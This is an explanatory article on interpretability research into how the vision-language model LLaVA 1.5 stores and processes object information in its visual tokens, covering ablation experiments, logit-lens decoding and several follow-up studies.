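# Interpreting Visual Processing in Vision-Language Models: The LLaVA Study by Neo, Barez, Torr and Colleagues

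## The study, its authors and the model it examines

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Many VLMs combine a separately trained image encoder and language model, with a small network between them that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to the image inside the language model, after this conversion. They worked mainly on LLaVA 1.5 7B, an open-source VLM with about seven billion parameters, and on a deliberately simple task, naming an object in a photograph.

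Neo, Barez, Torr and colleagues report three findings. Information about an object is mostly in the part of the input that corresponds to the object's location in the image. As that part passes through the layers of the language model, it becomes decodable into words that describe what is there. The model uses this information in its middle to late layers to produce its answer.

The language model holds more than 95% of the parameters in LLaVA 1.5 7B, so it is a natural place to study how the system processes images. Yet in 2024 researchers knew much less about how such a model processes an image than about how it processes a sentence. Neo and colleagues hoped that understanding this better would help to reduce hallucination (descriptions of things not in the picture) and to edit what a model has learned.

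### From photograph to next word

In one test, the researchers show the model an image of a dog on a truck, ask "What is on the truck?" and begin the answer with "It is a", so that the next word has to name the object.

Preprocessing crops the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, the size Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) set for LLaVA 1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, divides the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. The encoder is a transformer with 24 layers that produces one vector per patch. Its makers trained it together with a text encoder so that an image and its matching caption end up with similar vectors.

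The adapter, a two-layer network, then converts each patch vector into a vector of the size the language model expects. The resulting 576 visual tokens go before the question's tokens, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) also describes, and the language model processes the whole sequence. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, the language model is Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA 2 fine-tuned on conversations. It has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Neo and colleagues name Vicuna-13B, but that is the language model of the larger LLaVA 1.5, and their experiments, which run up to layer 31, fit Vicuna-7B.

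Inside the language model every position in the sequence, visual or textual, carries a vector, its hidden state. Write h_i^l for the hidden state at position i after layer l. Each layer updates it by addition:

h_i^l = h_i^(l-1) + a_i^l + f_i^l

Each layer adds two terms to what was already there, a_i^l from the attention sublayer and f_i^l from the feed-forward sublayer (also called the MLP). The feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, using a weighted average. The model computes a query vector for the position it is updating, and a key and a value for every position. The match between the query and a key determines how much of the corresponding value goes into the result. One attention head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k + M)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length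 of a key, and the softmax turns raw scores into weights that add up to one. Many heads run in parallel, and a final linear step merges their outputs.

M is the causal mask. It adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which brings that position's weight to zero, so each position can draw only on itself and on what came before. For a VLM this has a consequence that is easy to miss. With the image in front, the hidden states at the visual tokens cannot depend on the question. They come out the same whether the user asks about the dog, the truck or the weather, and any selection of what is relevant has to happen at the text positions that follow. (When training the original LLaVA, its makers put the image before the first question in some conversations and after it in others. The study concerns the image-first order.)

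After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position of the prompt, here the "a" of "It is a", by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "dog" gets the highest probability. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can also apply the matrix at earlier layers, or at a visual token, and see which words score highest. The study uses this method, called the logit lens, for its second finding.

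### Why the answer was not obvious

The adapter's outputs, called visual tokens, are soft prompts, which are input vectors that influence a language model without standing for any word in its vocabulary. Patches showing a dog, for example, don't turn into something close to the model's embedding of the word "dog". Earlier work, which Neo and colleagues cite, found that decoding an adapter's output through the vocabulary gives nothing meaningful. It was therefore unclear what form the visual information took and whether methods that researchers had developed on text would work on it.

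LLaVA's training gave another reason to doubt that its intermediate hidden states for image tokens would decode into sensible words. The usual explanation for why this works with text is that language models are trained to predict the next token at every position. Neo and colleagues stress that LLaVA's makers only fine-tuned it on multimodal conversation, with no next-token pretraining on image-text pairs.

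Liu, Li and colleagues introduced LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) and trained it in two stages. First they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the adapter, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They formatted each pair as a short conversation in which a request to describe the image is answered with the caption, but the objective was still to predict the caption token by token. Then they trained the adapter and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises, which a text-only GPT-4 had written from captions and object coordinates. LLaVA 1.5 kept the two stages, with 558,000 pairs in the first and a broader mixture of 665,000 samples in the second.

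In both stages of LLaVA's training, the loss covers only the assistant's replies. It doesn't reward a correct word at a visual position, so there was no direct pressure for hidden states there to become readable as words. The first stage did create indirect pressure, because it fits the adapter's output to a language model that had only processed text. Liu and colleagues describe this stage's purpose as aligning image features with that model's word embeddings. Some drift toward words is therefore less surprising than Neo and colleagues make it sound.

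It was also uncertain where information about the dog would be located. The image encoder's attention has no causal mask, so over 24 layers every patch can exchange information with every other. When that information reaches the language model, it could in principle be anywhere among the 576 tokens. Neo and colleagues took two conflicting hypotheses from earlier research.

The first possibility is that information about an object stays at that object's location in the image. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda, 2024) provides evidence for this. Joseph and Nanda studied vision transformers trained to sort images into the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They found that the late-layer vectors at an object's location tended to align with the vector for that object's class, although the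 individual patches had not been trained to do this. The result might not carry over to CLIP, which learns from captions rather than class labels.

The rival hypothesis is that the information is stored in register tokens. Darcet and colleagues reported in 2024 that vision transformers, including a CLIP variant, produce a few tokens with unusually large norms. These tokens occur at background patches and appear to encode features of the whole image. A language model could then get most of the information it needs from these few tokens and largely ignore the rest.

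If the first hypothesis is right, erasing the tokens on the dog should make the model fail to name it. If the second is right, erasing a few tokens of empty sky should matter more. Neo and colleagues ran both tests, and the results favoured the first hypothesis, that the information is at the object's location. LLaVA 1.5's training data may have helped keep it there. About 134,000 of the 665,000 fine-tuning samples come from datasets of image regions, with prompts that ask for a description of a marked region or for the coordinates of a described one. A model would struggle with those prompts if its visual tokens didn't preserve where things were in the image.

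### The precedent in text models

Neo and colleagues had a template for studying how the model gets from visual tokens to an answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two text models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right continuation is "Apple". They found a process that Neo and colleagues call refine-then-extract.

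In the early layers, the feed-forward sublayers add learned information about the subject ("Beats Music") to the hidden state at its last token. Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position of the prompt. Then, in the upper layers, attention at the final position extracts the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state.

The evidence for enrichment is fairly direct. When Geva and colleagues decoded GPT-2's hidden state for "Iron Man" at layer 40, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the input embeddings, even the best of a subject's tokens averaged only 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J. To test extraction, the researchers blocked attention from the final position to the subject, a method they named attention knockout.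 Blocking it in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They saw the extraction step in about 70% of predictions.

Neo and colleagues applied this to images by substituting the object's visual tokens for the subject. The analogy is loose. In the text case, "Apple" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from its parameters through enrichment. A photograph of a dog already contains the dog, so the model only has to convert one encoding of it into another. Neo and colleagues chose this simpler task knowingly. They mention a 2024 study by Basu and colleagues that applied the factual-recall setup to VLMs and found signs of a different route, with a summary of the image forming at an intermediate stage.

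The underlying language model also matters. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated this kind of analysis on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fit the earlier account, with early feed-forward sublayers contributing heavily to factual recall. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention mattered more. One of their three tests, which cut off the attention sublayers, did not show this. They concluded that the cut had not fully suppressed attention, and the result of a stricter knockout matched their first result. LLaVA 1.5 uses Vicuna, which descends from LLaMA, so its language model at least belongs to a family that fits the earlier account.

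### Authors, models and versions

According to the paper's note on contributions, Clement Neo of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore conceived the study, designed and ran the experiments and led the writing. Neo did this during an internship at the ERA-Krueger AI Safety Lab. The Torr Vision Group, Philip Torr's group at Oxford, hosted Neo and provided the computing power. Fazl Barez, also at Oxford, was the primary advisor and had a large part in the design and the write-up. Luke Ong, also of Nanyang, contributed to the writing and the literature review. Torr, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and David Krueger of the Montreal institute Mila gave advice and comments. The knockout method and the refine-then-extract account both come from Geva's earlier work. Barez is now a Senior Researcher at Oxford and leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab there, according to the University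 of Oxford's profile *Fazl Barez*.

Neo posted the first version on 9 October 2024 and a revised one on 26 April 2025, the day Neo and colleagues presented the work in a poster session at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The revision affects how strongly the evidence supports the findings. Every type of experiment uses LLaVA 1.5 7B. The only other model in the October version was LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a smaller language model, and only the erasure tests used it. That version's evidence that visual tokens become readable consisted of case studies.

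For the April version, the authors also counted how often the decoded words match the object across 170 photographs. They made a similar count for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model outside the LLaVA family, and repeated the attention knockout on LLaVA-Phi-3. These additions are in the appendices, and the argument in the main text is still based on LLaVA.

LLaVA 1.5 came out in October 2023, a year before the study appeared. Its training method has aged better than the model itself. *LoopVL* (September 2026) still begins with LLaVA's caption data and trains only the connection between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. But its language model is recurrent, so a finding about "middle to late layers" has no direct equivalent there. Neo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for VLMs with a very different architecture or training procedure.

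## Where information about an object is stored

To find out where LLaVA stores information about an object, Neo and colleagues erased some of the visual tokens and checked whether the model could still identify the object. They call the information "localised" if erasing tokens at the object's position impairs identification much more than erasing the same number elsewhere. This test can show which tokens the model needs, but not how those tokens encode the information.

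### How the test works

The photographs come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with outlined and labelled objects. Neo and colleagues wanted simple pictures, so they chose images with a target object of 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels, no second object of the same kind, and fewer than four labelled objects. They say the target takes up 2–4% of the image, though it would be nearer 1–2% of a 336 by 336 pixel square.

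LLaVA can also infer an object from the rest of the scene. It may mention a keyboard because it has detected a monitor and a mouse, and then erasing the keyboard's tokens would change nothing. To exclude such cases, the researchers made a copy of each image with noise covering the target object, and kept the image only if the model identified the object in the original but not in the masked copy. This left 4,318 images.

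The erasure itself, mean ablation, happens after the adapter and before the language model:

e_i' = ē if i is in S, and e_i' = e_i otherwise

Here e_i is the visual token at position i, S is the set of positions to erase, and ē is the mean of all visual tokens from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, some 29 million vectors. The result is a token that looks like image input but depicts nothing in particular. Visual tokens typically have much larger norms than text tokens, so a vector of zeros would be a stranger input than an average one. (The average preserves the norm only roughly, because the mean of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than they are.)

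Neo and colleagues then measured the effect with three kinds of prompt. They asked the model to describe the image and checked whether the description still contained the object's exact name. They asked "Is there a [object] in this image?" and checked whether the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They also wrote questions about 100 hand-picked images, such as "What is on the bed?", avoiding answers that could be guessed from the question, such as a pillow. Every score is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

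They chose the tokens to erase in five ways:

- the object tokens, meaning those whose patches contain the object;
- the object tokens plus a buffer, a ring of neighbouring tokens one or two wide;
- register tokens, which they picked out as tokens with a norm more than two standard deviations from the mean;
- random tokens;
- the tokens that matter most according to integrated gradients. This method moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its real value and adds up how much each token changes the model's score for "Yes".

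The gradient method is the serious competitor, since it looks for important tokens without any information about where the object is.

| Tokens erased (average number) | Description: LLaVA 1.5 | Description: LLaVA-Phi | Yes/no: LLaVA 1.5 | Yes/no: LLaVA-Phi | Questions: LLaVA 1.5 | Questions: LLaVA-Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.33% | 47.46% | 15.38% | 28.48% | 33.33% | 41.51% |
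| Object + 1 buffer (33.4) | 71.79% | 82.89% | 51.28% | 86.48% | 86.67% | 96.23% |
| Object + 2 buffer (60) | 76.92% | 89.56% | 64.10% | 95.49% | 92.22% | 100.00% |
| Register (3.1) | 5.13% | 7.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.33% | 1.89% |
| Top 10 by gradient | 20.51% | 25.26% | 2.56% | 4.30% | 6.67% | 24.53% |
| Top 20 by gradient | 33.33% | 41.14% | 20.51% | 9.63% | 17.78% | 37.74% |
| Top 40 by gradient | 48.72% | 61.49% | 35.90% | 26.64% | 50.00% | 56.60% |
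| Random 40 | 2.44% | 8.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random 250 | 24.39% | 20.61% | 0.00% | 1.84% | 16.67% | 15.09% |

(Higher numbers mean more damage. The original caption has this the wrong way round. The average token numbers for the object and register rows apply to LLaVA 1.5's descriptions and yes/no answers.)

Erasing about 33 tokens on and around the object eliminated 71.79% of LLaVA 1.5's correct descriptions, while erasing 40 random tokens eliminated only 2.44%. Even erasing 250 random tokens, more than two-fifths of the image, did less damage than erasing the dozen or so on the object.

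### Why the buffer matters

According to the abstract, accuracy "drops by over 70%" when object-specific tokens are erased. The drop is that large only when a buffer of surrounding tokens is erased too. Erasing the object tokens alone lowers LLaVA 1.5's accuracy by a third on descriptions and by 15.38% on yes/no questions. On the yes/no questions, the drop stays below 70% even with a buffer two tokens wide. With a one-token buffer, about 21 of the 33 erased tokens are outside the object.

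The advantage over the gradient method also shrinks without the buffer. On LLaVA 1.5's descriptions, ablating an average of 12.6 object tokens does as much damage as ablating the top 20 gradient tokens, which is still a modest advantage per token.

The model still describes the object in two-thirds of cases after the object tokens are erased. Context can't easily explain this, because the filter removed images where the model could name the object without its pixels. More likely, other tokens hold traces of the object. Most of these traces must be close by, since erasing the adjacent ring of tokens as well eliminates another 38% of the descriptions.

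The image encoder is a likely source of the difference between adding noise over the object and mean ablation. Noise hides the object before CLIP processes the image, but mean ablation comes afterwards, when the patches have already exchanged information. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) gives a rough idea of the amount of exchange by mapping how strongly each part of an image influences the final vector at one patch. In the vision transformers it covers, the patch's own area has by far the most influence and other patches contribute a little, with a wider spread in larger models.

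There is also evidence from LLaVA itself. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied whether models can identify parts of things, such as a cat's ear or a horse's tail, from the visual tokens at that part. Their data cover 2,840 such regions in 567 images. They blocked attention between the region and the rest of the image, in CLIP, in the language model or in both. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, while blocking it in both made the parts much harder to identify. The tokens at the ear therefore normally arrive with information about the rest of the cat, which CLIP has put there. (When the researchers blocked attention only in CLIP, the language model made up most of the loss.)

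This experiment shows information from the context flowing into a region. Explaining Neo's buffer requires information to flow from the object out to its surroundings. CLIP's attention runs in both directions, so the same mechanism should produce this outward flow, though this is an inference.

Some of the buffer effect could come from COCO's object outlines, which are coarse in places. Any part of an object outside its outline would survive the erasure, and even one missed patch is a substantial share of a target that covers only about a dozen.

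### How many images are behind the percentages

LLaVA 1.5's percentages don't look like they came from 4,318 images. With that many, scores could differ by as little as about 0.02 percentage points. But every description and yes/no score for object, register and gradient erasure is a whole multiple of 1/39, which fits a sample of 39 images. For example, 71.79% is 28/39, 48.72% is 19/39 and 5.13% is 2/39. A larger sample, such as 78, would also fit, but only if all twenty non-zero counts happened to be even. The random-token scores for descriptions fit 41 images instead.

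The same arithmetic gives plausible counts for other scores. LLaVA 1.5's scores on the hand-picked questions are multiples of 1/90 and LLaVA-Phi's are multiples of 1/53, as expected if the models initially answered 90 and 53 of the 100 questions correctly. LLaVA-Phi's description scores are consistent with a total of 1,140 images, and its yes/no scores with 488.

Neo and colleagues don't separately report how many images they scored, so the count of about 39 behind the main LLaVA 1.5 result is reconstructed from rounded percentages. If that count is right, the result is 28 out of 39, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 83%. The lead over the top 40 gradient tokens is then nine images on descriptions and six on yes/no answers.

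That would be weak evidence on its own. But on the 90 hand-picked questions the lead is 33, which is too large to be chance however the two sets of failures overlap. LLaVA-Phi's 82.89% on descriptions, from around 1,140 images, has a confidence interval of about 81% to 85%, far above the 61.49% for gradients. The finding seems reliable, though the exact size of the effect in LLaVA 1.5 is much less certain.

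### Were register tokens given a fair chance?

Neo and colleagues erased about three register tokens per image, fewer than the 33 tokens erased in the main comparison. The test is still informative despite the smaller number, because erasing even a few tokens should do severe damage if they hold most of what the model needs. With the register tokens erased, LLaVA 1.5 failed on only two of 39 descriptions.

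The choice of images is a bigger problem. The filter kept only pictures in which the model needed the object's own pixels, and the size limit kept only small objects, which a summary of the whole scene could easily leave out. The test is therefore evidence against register tokens being where the model stores information about small objects, but it doesn't show whether they store information about the scene as a whole, such as whether a photograph shows a kitchen. Even for objects, LLaVA-Phi's register tokens probably hold a little useful information, because ablating them lost 7.63% of descriptions, twice the loss from ablating five random tokens.

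### A second test, with a newer model

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, repeated the erasure test and fixed several of these weaknesses. They tested both sizes of LLaVA 1.5, as well as InternVL3.5 8B, a newer VLM with a different image encoder and language model. They corrected COCO's annotations and used objects that cover between 0.4% and 60% of the image. For the guessing filter, they removed each object with an inpainting program, which fills the gap with plausible background instead of noise. They kept only the objects that passed the filter for all three models, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images.

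They set two tasks. For classification, the model lists which of COCO's object categories appear in the image. For localisation, it gives the coordinates of a box around a named object. The localisation score is the average success rate at three thresholds, where the overlap between the predicted and true boxes must exceed 50%, 70% or 90% of the area the two boxes cover together.

| Tokens erased | LLaVA 7B: classification | LLaVA 7B: localisation | InternVL3.5: classification | InternVL3.5: localisation |
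|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.10% | 35.34% | 83.30% | 72.64% |
| Object's interior only | 55.29% | 31.73% | 81.85% | 72.35% |
| Object | 19.44% | 5.92% | 33.19% | 11.27% |
| Object + 1 buffer | 11.25% | 0.73% | 23.71% | 3.77% |
| Top tokens by gradient | 43.95% | 15.84% | 71.00% | 16.21% |
| Random | 56.58% | 35.09% | 83.02% | 70.46% |
| Register | 59.48% | 35.07% | 83.41% | 72.64% |

(These are accuracies, so lower numbers mean more damage. The gradient and random rows remove 8% of the tokens for LLaVA and 16% for InternVL, roughly matching the object row.)

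LLaVA's starting score of 58.10% is surprisingly low for objects that passed a filter for correct identification, which suggests that the filter used a different prompt. This doesn't affect the comparison between rows.

In the classification task, erasing the object tokens alone, without a buffer, removed two-thirds of LLaVA 7B's correct answers, twice the relative loss that Neo and colleagues found on descriptions. The objects were larger, averaging about 46 tokens against 12.6 in the description task, so less of the information about them could be in the surrounding tokens. More accurate object outlines probably also contributed to the larger loss. Erasing register tokens made no difference to either task. The same pattern appeared on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, where erasing the object tokens cut LLaVA 7B's accuracy from 73.41% to 31.37%.

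For the interior row, Schaumlöffel and colleagues shrank the erased area by one token on every side, which left the object's edge intact. LLaVA 7B lost only 2.8 points on classification and 3.6 on localisation, which makes it harder to argue that the information sits at the object's centre. The small loss is partly an artefact, because the smallest objects have no interior left to erase after shrinking. But it also fits the buffer result. The information is redundant, and the tokens at an object's edge can be enough for the model to name the object.

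Schaumlöffel and colleagues also found a likely reason for the weaker yes/no results in Neo's study. With the object painted out of the image, the three models still answered "yes" to a question about it in 56–70% of cases, but included it in a list in only 27–45%. A model with that habit will keep answering "yes" after an erasure that has really removed the object. (LLaVA-Phi's yes/no losses with a buffer were as high as its description losses, so the habit may vary between models.)

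Unlike LLaVA 1.5, InternVL processes a large image twice, once as a small overview and once as a set of detailed tiles, and passes both to the language model. Erasing the object from the overview alone lowered classification accuracy by 9.5 points, and erasing it from the tiles alone lowered it by 6.6. Erasing it from both lowered it by 50.1. Information about an object is still stored at the object's location, but in both the overview and the tiles, and either one is mostly enough for naming the object. The overview matters much more for drawing a box around the object. Erasing the object from the overview reduced performance on that task by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 for the tiles.

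### Does the order of the tokens matter?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues then shuffled the tokens but left them otherwise intact. Shuffling all the image tokens raised LLaVA 7B's classification score from 58.10% to 62.42% and lowered InternVL's only slightly, from 83.30% to 81.19%. Localisation fell sharply, to 1.90% for LLaVA 7B and 4.70% for InternVL.

The dog's identity is stored in the vectors that CLIP produced at the dog's patches, and it moves with those vectors if they are reordered. The language model can name the dog whatever their order, but it needs them in the right place in the sequence to draw a box around the dog, because the vectors hold little information about their own position by the time they leave the image encoder. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read a token's position and found that the encoder's last layers had lost most of this information, except at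 the corners of the image. Position became readable again inside the language model, which can work it out from the order of the tokens.

Shuffling only the tokens within the object left LLaVA 7B's localisation almost unchanged, at 35.30%. When the researchers copied random tokens from the object into a ring around it, the predicted boxes grew to match. They call this "containerization", meaning that object-related tokens mark out an area and their arrangement inside it is largely irrelevant.

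The evidence for that is good for LLaVA and weaker for InternVL. Shuffling within the object cut InternVL's localisation accuracy by nearly half, from 72.64% to 37.70%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe this drop as slight compared with the drop from a full shuffle, but a model that did not use the arrangement inside an object would not lose so much accuracy.

### Questions about where things are

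Naming an object and drawing a box around it both depend on the object's tokens, but judging its position relative to something else seems to depend on them much less. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Liu and colleagues who built LLaVA) used 614 photographs of paired objects, such as a mug to the left of a plate. They erased the tokens of either the target (the mug) or the reference object (the plate), then asked the model to draw a box around each and to choose the right relation from four options.

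In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, erasing the target's tokens cut its localisation score from 84.53% to 19.60%. The score for the other object's box barely changed, from 86.64% to 86.32%, which is strong evidence that the information is localised. Yet accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.11% to 94.79%. It fell to 89.74% when the erasure included a one-token buffer, while erasing an equal number of random tokens left it at 94.51%.

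LLaVA 7B scored 24.82% on the relation before any erasure, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so it provides little evidence here. The larger LLaVA scored only 40.23%, so the result is mainly about Qwen.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model needs a rough idea of the layout to judge a relation, but not exact object boundaries. But the model could still answer correctly after the erasure for simpler reasons. They erased one object at a time, and in a picture of a mug and a plate, a plate on the right suggests that the mug is on the left. Mean ablation also leaves a patch of identical average tokens where the mug was, and since the question names the mug, the model could treat that patch as the mug's location.

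## Whether visual tokens turn into words

The erasure tests show which tokens LLaVA needs to name a dog, but not what form the information takes in those tokens. To study this, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the visual tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method for text models in 2020.

### How the logit lens works

For the hidden state h_i^l at position i after layer l, the lens gives each word w in the vocabulary the probability

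p(w | h_i^l) = softmax(W_U h_i^l)_w

W_U, the unembedding matrix, holds one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. To score a word, the lens multiplies the word's row by the hidden state, number by number, and adds up the products. (Many vocabulary entries are only pieces of words, so a reading may be "swe" instead of "sweater".)

Each hidden state in LLaVA 1.5 7B has 4,096 numbers. Suppose each had only three, and the vocabulary was just "dog", "truck" and "the". At a patch showing a dog, the hidden state is (1, 1, 3) after an early layer and (3, 0, 3) after a late one.

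| Word | Row in W_U | Early score | Early probability | Late score | Late probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 21% | 6 | 82% |
| truck | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 21% | 0 | under 1% |
| the | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 3 | 58% | 4.5 | 18% |

The early reading is "the" and the late reading is "dog". Every word has a zero in third place, so the third number in the hidden state doesn't affect the lens's readings. If the early layers use that number to represent dogs, the information was there from the start, and the change in readings doesn't show that the model identified the dog only after the early reading.

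### What Neo and colleagues found

LLaVA is not trained to predict words at visual positions, so Neo and colleagues were surprised to find sensible words there. They suggest that transformers may build predictions by promoting concepts from the vocabulary even when they have only been fine-tuned on images.

To measure the effect, Neo and colleagues took 170 COCO photographs with objects of 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels, at least ten times the area of the objects in the erasure test. For each image, they found the layer where the object's class word was the top reading at the largest share of object positions. That share averaged 23.7%, and the best layer was on average 25.7 out of 33 (the 32 layers plus the input). In Qwen2-VL-2B, the same procedure on 253 images gave an average share of 6.5%, with the best layer at 25.1 out of 29. Qwen also had a few matches in its early layers, which the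 researchers attribute to a better initial mapping by its adapter.

The 23.7% figure is a poor estimate of how many tokens have readable content, because the measure has two opposing biases of unknown size. Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises the score, since no single layer used for all images could score higher. Requiring the exact class word lowers it, since a patch that decodes to a more specific word counts as a failure.

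The case studies suggest that the second bias matters. For a photograph of someone in a sweater, the readings include "diam" (probably "diamond") and "cross", which describe the pattern on the wool. For a child's face, they include "look" and "gaz" (probably "gaze"). In a picture of a switch, some patches decode to the Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month". This was unexpected because earlier research on Llama had found English words in the intermediate layers even when the text was in another language.

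In a photograph of apples, the lens instead showed numbers at background patches, which may refer to the count of apples. When Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens with the average token, the numbers still appeared and the model's description stayed the same. The replacement had removed whatever was specific to those patches, so the language model must have produced the numbers, perhaps from other parts of the image. A word that the lens finds at a patch therefore may not describe that patch, and the model may not need it.

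### Two parallel studies

Two other groups reported similar findings in late 2024. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that language models map different kinds of input, such as foreign languages, code, images and sound, into a shared space that is partly readable as English. In one test, they gave LLaVA-7B images of one solid colour. In the best intermediate layers, the top-ranked word was the right colour just over 20% of the time.

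That is low for a plain red square, and the prompt order may have raised it. The question "What is the color in the image?" came before the image, so the visual tokens could use information from the question, which they can't do in LLaVA's usual image-first order.

Wu and colleagues also ran a control that Neo's count lacks, comparing the lens probability of a patch's correct label with that of a random label. In LLaVA, the correct labels scored much higher than the random ones, which were close to zero. In Chameleon, a model that handles images and text in one network, the correct labels did better in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet replacing the hidden states of a coloured area in Chameleon with a vector made from another colour's word could make the model report the new colour. A model's visual positions can therefore respond to word vectors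 even when the lens reveals little in them.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the lens to ask whether an object is in the picture at all. They took the highest probability that an object's word reaches at any visual token in any layer, and called it the model's internal confidence in the object:

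c_o = max over l and i of p(o | h_i^l)

In LLaVA 1.5 7B and InstructBLIP, this value tended to be higher for objects that were in the image. It also separated real from hallucinated objects in the models' captions better than the word's output probability did. Mean average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, improved by 22.45% for LLaVA and 47.17% for InstructBLIP.

Jiang and colleagues then mapped the probabilities back onto the image to outline objects. The outlines labelled 76.16% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.28% for outlines based on LLaVA's attention. A method that uses CLIP directly, without a language model, achieved 75.57%. The word probabilities line up with the objects, but most of that spatial precision is already available in the image encoder.

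### Do the tokens change, or does the lens read late layers better?

The lens score rises towards the late layers in both LLaVA and Qwen. Neo and colleagues take this to mean that the model refines visual tokens towards words. But the unembedding matrix is trained on the output of the last layer, so the score could rise even if the tokens' content stayed the same. Testing whether the content changes requires a method that also works in early layers.

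Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. The study comes largely from Oxford, and Philip Torr co-authored both it and Neo's paper. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature has a description in words. The researchers connected a frozen CLIP to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and trained only a linear adapter between them. Because the language model never changed, they could use autoencoders that others had trained on its hidden states for text as a fixed reference at every layer.

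In early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed visual tokens poorly and used many features. Reconstruction improved and the number of features fell until both levelled off around layer 18 of 26. The descriptions of the strongest features also began to match the image around that layer, according to GPT-4o. This evidence supports the refinement account and doesn't rely on the unembedding matrix.

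Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, came to a different conclusion. They argue that the natural comparison for a visual token is a word in context, because a language model changes its representation of a word as it processes the surrounding sentence. They ran about three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored hidden states from eight layers. For a visual token, LatentLens finds the stored states that point in the most similar direction:

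similarity = cos(h_i^l, r_(j,t)^m)

Here r_(j,t)^m is the hidden state of word t in description j after layer m, which can differ from the visual token's layer. For example, a patch of a clock tower might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks".

Across 15 VLMs and all the layers they examined, Krojer and colleagues found that 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. (The 24% is not a replication of Neo's 23.7%, because it counts any related word among the top five, at patches from anywhere in the image, and is averaged over layers.) In the nine models they trained themselves, with frozen encoders and language models, most tokens were interpretable with LatentLens even at the input. The logit lens scored below 25% in the early layers of these models but reached 60–80% in the late layers of those based on the language model OLMo. Much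 of the rise seen with the logit lens therefore comes from the lens itself.

In an example with printed text, LatentLens returns "couch" at a patch where the logit lens returns "es" or "potato", which are plausible continuations of "couch". The language model seems to predict the next word at visual positions much as it does in text. This may be part of why the logit lens works on images at all, and another reason it misses content that LatentLens finds.

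LatentLens and the autoencoders compare visual tokens with different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. An autoencoder for layer 3 compares a visual token with text at layer 3. LatentLens can match it with text from any of the eight layers, and the best matches for visual tokens at the input usually come from later layers, often 8 or 16. A visual token may therefore enter the model already resembling partly processed text. It would then match text poorly in the first layers and well in the middle ones, even if the token hardly changed. Neither study tests this explanation, and the two used different models.

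Krojer and colleagues have evidence that the tokens change little. In their frozen models, a visual token's similarity to its own input vector often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. But visual tokens also had much larger norms than text tokens, often ten to a hundred times larger. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, and even a useful addition barely changes the direction of a very long vector, so high similarity doesn't show that the layers contributed nothing.

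The stability also may not carry over to LLaVA, whose makers fine-tuned the language model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which also has a fine-tuned language model, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10. In LLaVA 7B, the position information that Schaumlöffel and colleagues saw return inside the language model was easiest to read around layer 12. So the tokens in LLaVA do gain information inside the language model, but it is about their position rather than a word for what they show.

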